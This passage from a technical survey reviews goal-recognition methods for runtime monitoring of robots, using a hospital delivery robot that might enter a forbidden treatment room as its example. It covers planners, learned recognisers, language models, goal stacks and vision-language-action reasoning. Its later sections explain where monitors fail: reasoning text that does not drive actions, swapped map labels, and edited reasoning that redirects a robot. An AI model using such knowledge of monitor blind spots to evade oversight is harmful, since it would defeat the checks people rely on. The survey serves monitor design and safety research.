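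The second cost reflects whether a goal required the action or merely permitted it. Ramírez and Geffner give the example of an agent that can move only horizontally or vertically and has three possible goals, one straight ahead, one ahead to the left and one ahead to the right. The agent steps forward, which is on a shortest path to all three goals, so every detour is zero. But only an agent heading straight ahead had to step forward, since one heading left or right could have started sideways without taking a longer path. Their formula therefore gives the goal straight ahead the highest probability.

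The method considers only the best plan that contains the observed action and the best plan that doesn't, ignoring how many other plans are equally good. If four plans for a goal are equally good and only one contains the observed action, the action should have a probability of about a quarter, but the formula gives it a half. Ramírez and Geffner accept this as an approximation that works well when better plans are much more likely than worse ones. In a building with many equally short routes, the formula would overstate how likely a robot heading for a given destination is to make a particular turn.

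They illustrate the probabilistic version with an agent that wanders slightly on an 11-by-11 grid with six possible destinations. The agent's actions don't fit an optimal path to any of the six, so the 2009 rule would reject them all, while the 2010 version ranks them. Up to the third step it favours three destinations, none of them the true one. After the seventh step it favours two destinations, both still wrong, and the true destination leads alone only after the eleventh. The ranking was reasonable at each stage, since the agent was moving towards the favoured destinations, but a hospital that acted on a leading goal at step seven would have acted on the wrong one.

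Ramírez and Geffner then tested the method without robots, on six sets of simulated planning problems that included moving through a grid, delivering packages and stacking lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. In the block problems with half the actions visible, a planner that guarantees an optimal plan always put the true goal among the most probable, with about two goals tied for first place on average, and took 1,423 seconds per problem. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took 53 seconds, but the true goal was among the most probable only 54% of the time. A third planner, which kept improving its plans within a limit of 240 seconds, matched the slow planner's results.

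The grid problems, which most resemble a delivery robot's, were easier. Once 30% of the actions were visible, the true goal was always among those rated most probable, and the quick planner took about five seconds. These results slightly overstate how well the method works, because it treats efficient behaviour as more probable, and in four of the six sets, including the blocks and the grid, the agent followed the most efficient plans possible.

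The method solves two planning problems for each candidate goal, so the 20 words require 40, and another 40 whenever a new action arrives. An answer after 53 seconds would come too late for the delivery robot, which reaches the treatment-room door 30 seconds after the junction. Computers have become faster since 2010, but a general planner still does far more computation than is needed to predict a goal in a corridor.

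### How people infer goals

Psychologists arrived at nearly the same mathematics by studying human observers. In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe proposed that people infer someone's goal by running a model of planning backwards, considering what an agent with each goal would probably do and working out which goal best explains the movements. The paper compared several versions of the model with people's judgements in two experiments, one on goals inferred during the action and one on goals inferred afterwards. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) developed this into a broader account of how people understand action, in which observers expect agents to plan approximately rationally given their beliefs.

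Those beliefs matter for robots too. A robot with an outdated map may take a longer route because it believes a door is locked. If the monitor measures that route on the hospital's correct map, it will see a large detour and judge the robot's true goal to be less likely. Ideally, the monitor should calculate costs on the robot's own map.

This work supports the method as a description of how people reason, and it suggests that staff would find the monitor's conclusions natural. It doesn't show that those conclusions are correct for a neural network. If people's judgments and the monitor's conclusions both depend on the assumption that agents act efficiently, an inefficient controller can cause the same errors in both, so a nurse's agreement with the monitor is not an independent check on it.

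### A cheaper calculation for routes

If the candidate goals are places, most of the planning is unnecessary. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) replaces the second of Ramírez and Geffner's costs, that of the best plan that avoids the observed actions, with the cost of the lowest-cost path from the start to the goal. Subtracting this from the first cost gives the size of the robot's detour. The lowest-cost path from the start doesn't depend on what the robot does later, so a program can calculate its cost once and store it. Masters and Sardina proved that the simpler difference gives the same result in every case but one, and they report that it takes less than half the time to calculate.

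If the robot has strayed from the lowest-cost path, that path can't contain the observed positions. It is therefore also the lowest-cost path that avoids them, so the two costs are equal. The exception is when every lowest-cost path to a goal runs through the observed positions, as with the goal straight ahead in the earlier example. The original difference is then negative and the simpler one is zero.

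Masters and Sardina consider the exception unimportant because it hardly changes the overall distribution, but it could matter at the junction. If the only other way to the treatment room is ten metres longer, the service passage is the robot's only sensible route there. With β at 0.5 per metre and Ramírez and Geffner's likelihood formula, the simpler difference gives the treatment room a probability of 10.4%, while the original gives it 18.7%. The table's 15.9% differs from both because it comes from the plain exponential. The risk estimate would differ by nearly the same factor. A likelihood cannot exceed 1, so the exception can at most double it. That error is small compared with the uncertainty in β, but still worth knowing about when the affected goal is the forbidden one.

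Their second result is more surprising. To rank the destinations, an observer needs only the agent's present location and its starting point. The cost of the path so far is the same whichever goal the robot has, so when the monitor compares goals it cancels out, leaving

cost from here to the goal − cost from the start to the goal

If all goals start out equally probable, as Masters and Sardina assume, the goal with the lowest value is the most probable. With the plain exponential likelihood, the path cancels out of the probabilities as well as the ranking, whatever the starting probabilities are. A hospital could therefore calculate the three percentages for every square metre of floor in advance and look them up as the robot passes. Masters and Sardina suggest that airport security could watch the few spots where a person's presence alone makes a particular boarding gate their most likely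 destination, without tracking people through the terminal.

This saving also means that a robot that circled the ward three times before reaching the passage would get the same goal probabilities as one that drove straight there, although the circling might be the first sign of a fault. A separate check on the length of the path would detect the circling.

The method needs a map with travel costs, a starting point and a list of destinations. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of destinations, but if the costs are stored, each destination requires only a look-up and a subtraction, so the method could easily handle a list of 200 rooms.

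### Missions with conditions

A robot's goal may be as simple as going to the pharmacy, but a hospital may also care whether it intends to visit two wards in turn, or to reach the laundry while keeping out of the treatment room. *Predictive Runtime Monitoring for Mobile Robots using Logic-Based Bayesian Intent Inference* (Yoon and Sankaranarayanan, 2021) calls such goals intents and writes them in temporal logic. This is a formal language for statements about what happens over time. It has symbols for "eventually" and "always", so one candidate might be "eventually the laundry, and always not the treatment room". The paper considers only combinations of places to reach and places to avoid, because a finite stretch of movement can show whether the robot has fulfilled or violated such a goal. This excludes goals such as visiting a place infinitely often, which no finite observation could confirm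 or rule out.

Their monitor divides the map into cells. For each formula it combines the map with a small state machine that records which conditions the robot has met so far, and it searches the combination for the cheapest way to satisfy the formula. It then treats each move as a choice among neighbouring cells:

P(next cell | goal) ∝ exp(−β × (cost of the step + cheapest cost of completing the goal from there))

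Dividing these values by their sum over all the neighbouring cells turns them into probabilities, and Bayes' rule then updates the probability of each goal after every step. Here each update uses only the latest step, so applying it to the goals' current probabilities doesn't count any step twice.

The monitor forecasts positions by drawing a goal at random according to the current probabilities, drawing a step that suits that goal, and repeating. Many simulated paths give a distribution over future cells. In one example, the robot is travelling in a straight line and the monitor assigns a high probability to a right turn, which it could not have predicted by extending the line.

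Yoon and Sankaranarayanan tested the forecasts on simulated robot paths and on 277 stretches of human movement from THÖR, a public dataset recorded in a room of 8.4 by 18.8 metres with five goal locations and an obstacle. They tested forecasts 5, 10 and 15 steps ahead. The forecasts were correct nearly 70% of the time at 10 steps and less often at 15, and the results were similar for people and simulated paths.

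The test behind this figure was lenient. A forecast counted as correct if it gave the true cell a probability of at least 1%, so a monitor could spread its forecast over as many as 100 cells and still be counted as correct. On the grid for the THÖR room, ten one-cell steps cover only about two to four metres. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan also scored predicted positions rather than inferred goals. A robot in the shared corridor will be in the same cell ten steps later wherever it is going, so a monitor can predict its position well and still infer the wrong goal.

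A hospital would need to change how the monitor handles goal switches before using it to estimate risk. Robots sometimes switch goals, and once the monitor assigns nearly all the probability to one goal, its estimate is slow to change. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan therefore blend the probabilities with an even split after every step, giving the split a weight of 30%. This makes the monitor responsive, but it also erases the starting probabilities. With three candidate goals, the treatment room's probability rises from 2% to 11.4% after one step along the shared corridor, where the robot's movement carries no information about its goal. After five such steps it reaches 28%, so alarms would sound on every run. The hospital could avoid this by blending with its own starting probabilities of 80%, 18% and 2% instead, probably with a much smaller weight, since a delivery robot rarely changes its destination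 from one step to the next.

The monitor needs a complete, current map and works only for missions that the formulas can express. Its running time depends heavily on the number of labeled places on the map. The robot's goal may be to reach or avoid each place, so *K* places give 2^*K* candidate goals. Three places give 8 candidates and five give 32, the two sizes tested, but 20 places give more than a million. With 32 candidates, the time for Bayesian inference on a laptop rose from 0.16 to 2.13 (presumably seconds) when the grid grew from 20 by 20 to 100 by 100. Accuracy also fell when there were more candidates. For a hospital with 20 rooms, it would be better to list the few dozen missions considered plausible or dangerous than to generate every combination.

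*Temporal Logic-Based Intent Monitoring for Mobile Robots* (Yoon and Sankaranarayanan, 2023) added a second level of inference for missions that repeat indefinitely, such as going back and forth between two stations. The lower level infers the next stop from the robot's path, much as before. The upper level holds a list of candidate missions, each represented by a state machine, and updates their probabilities whenever the robot reaches a labelled place. It also tracks the robot's progress through each mission, so it can predict the stops after the next one.

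A mission that never ends has an infinite total cost. Giving later steps less weight can make the total finite, but a robot that has not started its rounds can then reduce its cost to zero by postponing them forever. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan also define a cost that covers only the steps up to the end of the first round, which removes the incentive to delay. The choice of cost affects which behaviour the monitor treats as efficient.

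The two-level version was tested on THÖR recordings of nine people moving among six regions, some with set jobs and some playing visitors who wandered about. It reportedly identified people's roles from fairly short observations and was effective at predicting the next three destinations of those who behaved rationally, even when the list of possible missions included misleading ones. This evidence comes from people in one room, not from a robot with a learned controller.

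The 2023 list includes a default mission that permits any behaviour. When the robot's stops fit none of the specific missions, the default becomes more probable. This partly solves the problem in the three-destination example, because the monitor can now report that none of the specific missions explains the stops well. The hospital would still have to decide how much harm to expect from an unexplained mission.

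### Tasks made of smaller tasks

A hierarchical task network represents a large job as smaller tasks, each of which may have several possible methods. "Restock the ward", for example, might consist of collecting a box, delivering it and returning the empty one. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) uses these networks to calculate goal probabilities, and describes its method as the first to combine planning, hierarchy and probability. An earlier recogniser for the same kind of network only accepted or rejected each goal, and in practice returned the goal that could be reached with the least effort by a plan that fitted the actions.

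Choosing the goal with the shortest plan is a mistake when goals differ in size. For example, a small job might normally take 10 steps but need 14 to account for the observed actions, while a large job normally takes 20 steps and includes those actions anyway. The older recogniser picks the small job because 14 is less than 20. The method of Zhang and colleagues compares each job with its own normal plan, so it can favour the large job, which explains the actions without any extra steps.

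Zhang and colleagues model behaviour in three stages. The agent chooses how to break down the task, preferring methods that take less effort, then carries out the available steps in random order, and the observer sees part of the result. For each goal, the method compares the best plan that fits the observations with the best plan overall. This would take two planner calls per goal, and the main test had more than 1,000 goals, which were combinations of starters, main courses and desserts in a simulated kitchen. The researchers therefore calculate probabilities only for the five goals with the shortest plans that fit the observations. This reduces the number of planner calls from over 2,000 to at most ten.

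The table shows how often the single most probable goal was the true one when every action up to that point was visible:

| Share of the plan observed | Three-stage method | Older recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.5% | 6.0% |
| 40% | 44.0% | 32.6% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 80.9% |
| 80% | 80.3% | 91.5% |

The new method does better than the older recogniser early in the task, when a warning is most useful, but worse later. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to a mismatch between the test data, which came from planners that minimise cost, and their three-stage model, which assumes an agent that does so less strictly. A simpler version of their method, based on plan cost alone, scored about the same as the older recogniser late in the task. The assumption about how the agent behaves therefore affected the ranking at least as much as the hierarchy did. Nobody knows which assumption suits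 a given neural network before observing its behaviour.

In a second set of problems, called Monroe, the new method's top three goals included the true one 65% of the time after a tenth of the plan was visible. The older recogniser was right 30% of the time, but it gives only one answer, so the comparison favours the new method. Both reached 100% once 30% of the plan was visible, because the plans in that set diverge early. Zhang and colleagues had removed the problems that took the older recogniser longest.

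Hierarchical recognisers can also fail because of one irrelevant action. A delivery robot would produce such actions every day, for example by backing up to let a trolley pass. When Zhang and colleagues inserted a step that added milk to a second pan while an agent was cooking spaghetti carbonara, the older recogniser inferred that the agent was also making vanilla pudding. When they inserted a stray portion of spaghetti instead, it returned no explanation. Their own framework allows for irrelevant actions by giving them a low probability, but that requires a type of planner they didn't have, so this remains a theoretical result.

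In the kitchen, the new method averaged 23.9 seconds per problem, compared with 5.1 for the older one. The delivery robot would cover most of the 30 metres to the treatment-room door in 23.9 seconds. A recogniser trained on recorded behaviour can answer faster because it has done most of its computing beforehand. The new method also requires someone to write the whole task network by hand, including the networks for jobs the robot is not supposed to do.

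Limiting the calculation to five goals is sensible for guessing a menu but dangerous for assessing risk. The program chooses the five by plan length, which is unrelated to danger. Any other goal gets zero probability, so it adds nothing to the risk estimate, however severe its harm. A hospital using this shortcut should always keep the treatment room on the list and let the program choose the other four.

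## Learned goal recognisers and language models

Planning-based recognition needs a written description of what the robot can do, and enough time to plan while the robot is moving. An expert has to design the description carefully, and *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022) points out that such descriptions often cope badly with noise. Learned recognisers use training to replace the description, the planning during operation, or both. The same paper proposed an influential version.

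### A separate policy for each goal

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, usually in simulation, which actions earn the most reward. For goal recognition, engineers train it once for each candidate goal and reward it for reaching that goal. This produces, for each goal, either a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward of taking an action in a given situation, or a policy, which chooses the action. A policy is also a controller, but this section uses "policy" for one trained for comparison and "controller" for the program that runs the robot. While the robot runs, the monitor finds the goal whose Q-function or policy best matches the robot's actions.

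Suppose engineers have trained three policies in a simulated copy of the hospital floor, one for each destination. At the junction, the robot turns left at 30 degrees per second. The pharmacy policy would go straight on from the same position, the laundry policy would turn left at 12 degrees per second and the treatment-room policy would turn left at 28. (These numbers are invented.) The differences are 30, 18 and 2, so the treatment room fits best. A recogniser called DRACO averages such differences over all observed steps. Its policies are neural networks, so it can handle continuous positions and speeds. GRAQL, built by Amado and colleagues, keeps its Q-values in a table and works only with discrete states and actions, such as moves between the squares of a grid.

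The comparison ignores the starting probabilities, so a slightly better fit is enough to rank the treatment room above the pharmacy. To get goal probabilities, a hospital could convert the differences into likelihoods with an exponential formula and then apply Bayes' rule, but it would have to estimate β again.

Learned goal recognisers still need a model of the building. In *General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Elhadad, Morrissey and Mirsky (2026) list the need for a simulator during training as a limitation. Someone has to build one that resembles the hospital closely enough. With the simulator, engineers can train a policy to enter the treatment room even if the robot has never gone there. But that policy may reach the room differently from the robot's own controller.

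### Adding a goal without starting again

If the hospital opens a second storeroom, GRAQL and DRACO both need a new policy for it, and training may fail. In *General Dynamic Goal Recognition*, Elhadad and Mirsky (2025) trained a policy to reach one corner of a simulated four-room maze. One attempt succeeded after a few hundred thousand updates. Another attempt, which differed only in its random seed, had still not succeeded after about 2 million.

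A goal-conditioned policy avoids this by taking the destination as an extra input. It trains on random destinations and learns to reach any of them, so adding the storeroom only requires entering its coordinates. In the same maze, Elhadad and Mirsky needed about 2 million updates to train one, but it then performed nearly optimally for destinations throughout the maze.

Elhadad and colleagues tested a recogniser that uses such a policy, called GC-AURA, on a simulated Panda robot arm reaching for a point. Each of the 20 problems had four candidate goals, and the recogniser received 10% of the arm's actions. GC-AURA scored higher than DRACO, reaching the maximum of 1 on the F-score, which penalises both missed and false identifications. Training GC-AURA's policy fully took about 1,400 iterations, compared with 400 for each DRACO policy, so GC-AURA needs less training when there are four or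 more goals. Some of the arm's actions were random, but it is unclear how many because the paper's definition of its noise levels appears to be reversed.

Meta-learning handles new buildings as well as new goals. It trains a policy on many different environments so that the policy needs only a little extra training for a new one. Elhadad and colleagues tested their version, Meta-AURA, on a nine-by-nine grid and a continuous maze. The table gives average F-scores.

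| Test | Share of run observed | Meta-AURA | DRACO | GRAQL | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 2 goals | 10% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Grid, 3 goals | 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Grid, 2 goals | 30% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Grid, 3 goals | 30% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Maze, 2 or 3 goals | 1% | 0.90 | 0.40 | not tested | not tested |
| Maze, 2 or 3 goals | 3% | 1.00 | 0.90 | not tested | not tested |

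On the grid, Meta-AURA's advantage was in training time, as it needed about 100 iterations for each new goal, while DRACO needed 350 and GRAQL 700. Once trained, Meta-AURA and DRACO recognised a goal in about 0.13 seconds, compared with two seconds for Ramírez and Geffner's planning method. At one metre per second, the delivery robot would travel 13 centimetres in the shorter time and two metres in the longer, so either would be fast enough at the junction. The accuracy figures are less certain, because Elhadad and colleagues used only ten problems for each number of goals, and ten correct answers out of ten are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%.

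The planner's low scores may partly reflect justified uncertainty about the goal. A recogniser that always returns both of two possible goals gets an F-score of 0.67, and one that always returns all three of three gets 0.50. The planner was therefore probably returning ties, which is reasonable on an open grid where many routes are equally short. The learned recognisers may have broken those ties by learning habits that similarly trained agents share, such as going right before going down. This would help a hospital only if its robot had the same habits.

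### Recognition by resemblance

Shamir and Mirsky, in *GRAML*, add new goals by comparing whole runs. They train a neural network on pairs of runs so that it converts each run into a list of numbers, with similar lists for runs to the same goal and different lists for runs to different goals. The similarity of two runs is

similarity = exp(−sum of the absolute differences between their lists)

which is 1 when the lists are identical and approaches 0 as they diverge. To add a goal, the recogniser needs at least one example run. It cuts the example to the same length as the run it is observing and compares the two. With several examples for each goal, it picks the goal with the highest average similarity.

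One recorded delivery might be enough for the new storeroom. Staff could record an example for the treatment room by steering the robot there remotely while the room was empty, but the example would then show their driving rather than the robot's. GC-GRAML, one version of the method, needs no recordings because it generates its examples with a goal-conditioned policy.

*Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) compared these recognisers on a larger set of simulated problems. Each cell below gives the accuracy after the first 30% of a run, then the accuracy after the whole run.

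| Simulated environment | DRACO | GC-AURA | GC-GRAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 90%, 98% | 87%, 98% | 82%, 90% |
| Parking a car | 100%, 95% | 53%, 53% | 54%, 85% |
| Four-room maze | 56%, 87% | 22%, 22% | 68%, 97% |
| Maze with an obstacle | 57%, 87% | 25%, 25% | 36%, 60% |

GC-AURA did well with the arm, as in the other study, but in the remaining three environments it was no more accurate after the whole run than after 30% of it. In the four-room maze it did little better than guessing among about five goals. Its policy was trained for 1 million steps there, which may be too few, since Elhadad and Mirsky needed about 2 million updates in a similar maze. However, GC-GRAML also relies on a goal-conditioned policy and reached 97%, so the problem may be how GC-AURA compares actions with its policy. Either way, a recogniser that accepts a new goal without retraining can't necessarily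 identify it, so the hospital would have to test each new destination.

A recogniser's accuracy also depends on which part of the run it is given. Shamir and colleagues print the output of one GC-GRAML test in the parking environment. The recogniser identified a third of the goals from the first 30% of each run, and all of them from the same share of moments scattered over the whole run. There were probably only three cases of each kind, but the scattered moments clearly helped because they can include the car pulling into its space. A monitor at the junction has only the beginning of the run.

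Recognition is probably easier in these simulations than it would be in a hospital. Shamir and colleagues provide a collection of trained agents that both generate the observed behaviour and support the recognisers. If the observed agent and the recogniser's policy were trained in similar ways, they may resemble each other more than either resembles a commercial robot's controller.

### Decision trees that engineers can check

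Goal recognisers can also be trained on recordings of real behaviour. *GRIT* (Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2021) used them to predict which exit a vehicle would take. Engineers can prove statements about what its recogniser will output. According to the paper, such proofs were not possible for the neural networks it was compared with.

GRIT trains a decision tree for each combination of exit and manoeuvre, such as turning left. The tree tests the vehicle's lane, speed, angle and surroundings, starting with a likelihood of 0.5 and multiplying it by a weight after each test. In one tree, being in the correct lane for going straight on multiplies the likelihood by 1.97, but being angled to the left then multiplies it by 0.30, which brings it down to about 0.29. GRIT then applies Bayes' rule, using how often vehicles took each exit in the training data, so its output is a probability that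 takes base rates into account, as the risk formula requires.

Brewitt and colleagues tested GRIT on recorded traffic at three German junctions and a roundabout. A neural network was the most accurate method overall. GRIT did about as well at two junctions and slightly worse at the other two sites. A planning-based recogniser was less accurate than both, partly because its planner sometimes found no route to the vehicle's true goal, so the recogniser gave that goal a probability of zero. This happened in 1% to 10% of samples, depending on the site. If the delivery robot's recogniser made the same error with the treatment room, the risk estimate would leave out most of the robot's risk.

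To check a tree, engineers translate it into logical statements and describe a property it should have. A program called an SMT solver then searches for inputs that violate the property. If none exist, the property holds for every possible input. One property was that being in the correct lane for a goal should never make that goal less likely, other things being equal. It held for 43 of the 47 trees. Another property, about vehicles that had stopped for oncoming traffic, held for 44. The checks took an average of 65 milliseconds per tree.

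When a property fails, the solver returns a counterexample. In one, a vehicle was moving slowly in the wrong lane for a turn, and the tree rated it as likely to turn. Brewitt and colleagues judged this reasonable, since the driver might have slowed down to turn. The check had exposed an error in the engineers' expectations, which had made the property too strict.

A hospital might similarly prove that its monitor always gives the treatment room a probability of at least 50% when the robot is at the door and facing it. The proof would not show that the robot intended to enter, or that the scanner had measured the robot's position correctly. A tree also needs recorded runs to each goal, and the hospital has almost none to the treatment room.

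### Language models as recognisers

A large language model can attempt goal recognition without any training on the hospital's robot. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues tested four models this way in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (May 2026). GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 were commercial models from OpenAI, and GPT-5.4 was the company's most advanced at the time. The other two, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 3.5-9B, were smaller and ran on a local machine.

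The problems came from four standard planning domains: stacking blocks, activities on a campus, deliveries by lorry, and robots moving containers at a dock. No actual robots took part. Each prompt contained a formal description of the available actions, the starting situation, the candidate goals and the observed actions. The language model therefore replaced the planner, but somebody still had to write the domain description. The model had to give every goal a score, with the scores adding up to 1, and then explain its reasoning. An answer counted as correct if the true goal had the highest score or tied for it.

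Gusmão and colleagues compared the models with a landmark-based recogniser, which is related to the planning methods but faster. A landmark is something that every plan for a goal must include. For example, every route into the treatment room must pass through its door. The recogniser works out each goal's landmarks in advance and favours the goal with the largest share of its landmarks already achieved. The table gives accuracy over all four domains.

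| Share of actions observed | Landmarks | GPT-OSS | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% | 3% |
| 30% | 59% | 69% | 37% | 32% | 7% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% | 7% |
| 70% | 87% | 86% | 55% | 38% | 21% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% | 25% |

When only 10% of the actions are visible, the landmark method scores 39% and GPT-OSS 28% on a measure that gives correct answers less credit for naming more goals. Without that adjustment GPT-OSS has a large lead, but it named 4.9 goals per problem on average, while the landmark method named 1.3. With every action visible, GPT-OSS is slightly ahead on the adjusted measure, by 94% to 89%.

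GPT-4o was no more accurate when given all the actions than when given a tenth of them. GPT-5.4 became less accurate as the share of actions it was given rose from 10% to 30%, as it narrowed its answer from 4.6 goals to 2.0 and often dropped the true one. Qwen 3.5 frequently returned nothing. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that the models differ mainly in how well they combine new evidence with prior knowledge.

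The format of the test may explain part of the difference. GPT-OSS produced roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (pieces of words) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o. Since the prompt asked for the scores before the explanation, the two commercial models probably did much less reasoning before scoring the goals. Gusmão and colleagues suggest testing a prompt that asks for the explanation first. Their prompt also didn't mention that actions might be missing from the record, and GPT-OSS once gave every goal the same score because the incomplete sequence looked impossible.

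Because of the extra reasoning, GPT-OSS averaged about 100 to 130 seconds per problem on a modest graphics card, while GPT-4o took about 10 seconds and the landmark method about three. GPT-OSS would therefore return a prediction long after the delivery robot had reached the treatment-room door.

The scores would also be a poor basis for a risk estimate. GPT-4o's explanations often contradicted its scores, and it tended to favour the first goal listed, so listing the treatment room first could change the estimated risk. A hospital could detect this order effect by repeating the question with the goals in a different order, but this would add delay.

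Gusmão and colleagues excluded noisy observations, so every action in their records had happened, even if others were missing. Their results don't show what a language model would do if a misaligned scanner reported that the robot had entered a passage it had only driven past. The robot-arm test with random actions doesn't show this either, because the arm moved erratically but its movements were recorded correctly.

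### What each method needs

None of the tests in this section used a physical robot. Brewitt and colleagues studied real vehicles in ordinary road traffic, and the other tests used simulations or written planning problems. The studies also differ in their candidate goals, their scoring rules and which part of the run they reveal to the recogniser, so accuracy figures from different tests in the table below cannot be used to rank the methods. Even within one test, a method can have high accuracy for the most probable goal but give poor estimates for a rare and dangerous one.

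| Method | Data needed | Prior knowledge | Measured accuracy | Test setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAQL | Simulated practice for each goal | Simulator with separate states and actions | F-score 0.64 to 0.75 with 10% observed | Simulated grid |
| DRACO | Simulated practice for each goal | Simulator | 56% to 100% from the first 30% | Simulated arm, parking and mazes |
| GC-AURA | Simulated practice with varied goals | Simulator that accepts any goal | 22% to 87% from the first 30% | Simulated arm, parking and mazes |
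| Meta-AURA | Practice in varied environments, then a little for each goal | Simulators with the same kinds of state and action | F-score 0.90 with 10% observed | Simulated grid |
| GC-GRAML | Simulated runs to varied goals | Simulator that accepts any goal | 36% to 82% from the first 30% | Simulated arm, parking and mazes |
| GRIT | Recorded runs at each site | Road map, goal locations and chosen features | Close to a neural network at two sites, slightly lower at two | Recorded road traffic |
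| GPT-OSS | None for the task | Written description of actions, start and goals | 67% with 10% observed, 97% with all | Written planning problems |
| Landmarks | None | Written description of actions, start and goals | 45% with 10% observed, 99% with all | Written planning problems |

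## Reading goals from a robot's stated plans and internal states

The recognisers described so far infer a goal from outside the robot, so they cannot distinguish between the three destinations while the robot is in the corridor that leads to all of them. The controller may have chosen a destination long before the junction. A monitor with access to the robot could look for that destination in a plan the robot stores as data, in text it writes before acting, or in the numbers inside its neural network. The stored plan is the easiest to read and the network is the hardest. In each case, the monitor also needs evidence that what it reads affects the robot's movement, because otherwise it is a poor guide to where the robot will go.

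### Goals stored as data

Belief-desire-intention robots store their goals explicitly. The robot's beliefs are database entries, such as "door 4: open". Its desires are outcomes it could pursue, and its intentions are the goals and plans it has committed to. It can hold its intentions in a stack, with the overall goal at the bottom and the current step on top. The delivery robot's stack might contain, from bottom to top, "return medicines", "reach pharmacy" and "pass double doors", and the monitor can read the destination from the middle entry.

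The monitor can also look further ahead, because the robot takes its plans from a library written by engineers. Barkan and Kaminka, in *Robots Predictive Execution Monitoring in BDI Recipes*, describe a plan as a network of behaviours. Some links break a behaviour into smaller ones, and others set the order in which behaviours run. Each behaviour has conditions that must hold before it starts, conditions that end it, and a list of the beliefs it may change. A program can follow the links from the current behaviour to work out which behaviours may come next and which are bound to fail.

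Barkan and Kaminka give the example of a Mars rover that needs its drill only at the last of three sites. If the drill breaks on the way to the first, most robots of this kind don't detect the problem until the last site, because they check only the current step. Barkan and Kaminka's program simulates the remaining steps instead. The library lists the beliefs that a behaviour may change but not their new values, so the program marks those values as unknown and treats them as satisfying any condition. This never rules out a step the robot could take, though it may keep some the robot couldn't. The opposite assumption made the program predict that almost every plan would fail completely. A hospital should also treat unknown values as satisfying any condition, because this keeps the treatment room among the candidate goals whenever the robot could go there.

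Looking ahead takes a lot of computation. If each step can end in *t* ways, a chain of *n* steps has up to *t*^(*n*−1) possible outcomes, which is 19,683 for ten steps with three endings each. Barkan and Kaminka tested their program on randomly generated plans, not on robots. The basic version ran out of time even on some of the smaller plans. After they made it merge paths that reach the same behaviour with the same beliefs, it finished every plan of 40 behaviours within an hour, at least when each behaviour had only one condition for ending, but very few plans of 3,906. Published robots of this type have between a few dozen and well over a hundred behaviours.

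Engineers have good reason to think that an explicit goal drives action, because the robot's program chooses behaviours from the same goal stack that the monitor reads. They can check this by changing the goal in simulation and seeing whether the robot goes somewhere else. The stack is less reliable as a guide to where in the building the robot will go. If somebody has swapped two labels on the robot's map, the stack will show "laundry" while the robot drives into the treatment room.

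The monitor should therefore treat the stack as evidence and apply Bayes' rule again. In our invented example, the probabilities after the turn at the junction were 31.6% for the pharmacy (A), 52.5% for the laundry (B) and 15.9% for the treatment room (C). Suppose the stack now shows "laundry", as it does on 98% of runs to the laundry and 1% of runs to the pharmacy. If it also does so on 1% of runs to the treatment room, the probability of C falls to 0.3% and the estimated risk falls from 0.00033 to about 0.000016. But if half the runs to the treatment room result from swapped labels, the stack shows "laundry" on those runs too. The probability of C then falls only to 13.3%, and the risk is about 0.00027, roughly 17 times higher than in the first case. The hospital can't tell from ordinary deliveries which case it is in, because the robot goes to the treatment room so rarely that the stack's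 overall accuracy is almost the same in both.

### Reasoning written before acting

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. It has no goal stack, but some generate a few sentences about the scene and the next step before they act. When instructed to turn on a stove, one model located the stove and its knob and gave its immediate goal as rotating the knob. A monitor can match the objects or places named in this text against its list of candidate goals.

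The text may still have no influence on the actions, since a network can produce both from the same images. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) calls such reasoning "decorative" and warns that training a model on worked examples cannot guarantee that its text affects its actions. The paper presents a model, also named DeepThinkVLA, that writes new reasoning before each batch of ten actions. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tested this model by replacing the names of objects in its instruction, its reasoning or both. For example, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". The tests used ten simulated tabletop tasks that share one scene, so the camera image alone could not reveal which task the robot had.

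| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written by the model | 97.3% |
| Correct | Names the wrong object | 76.5% |
| Names the wrong object | Written by the model from that instruction | 11.5% |
| Names the wrong object | Correct text put back | 59.3% |

Each row covers 600 runs. Putting the correct reasoning back improved success on all ten tasks, by between 10 and 87 percentage points, so the reasoning text does influence the actions. Trinh and colleagues had predicted success would be 5 to 15 points below the normal rate, but the gap was 38 points. The instruction evidently has its own influence, although part of the gap may come from giving the model two conflicting texts.

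The row with a correct instruction and wrong reasoning is the most useful for judging a monitor. The reasoning text named the wrong object throughout, but the robot still completed its assigned task about three-quarters of the time. A monitor that relied on the text would have predicted the wrong goal in all of those successful runs. However, the researchers planted these errors, and a model's own mistaken reasoning might match its actions more closely.

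Other models may depend much more on their written reasoning. Trinh and colleagues cite a study of a model called GraspVLA that paired the reasoning for one task with the instruction for another. The robot completed the task described in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never completed the instructed task. A hospital therefore can't assume that a result for one model holds for another. It should also restrict who can edit the reasoning, because if a robot follows that text, anyone who can change it can control what the robot does.

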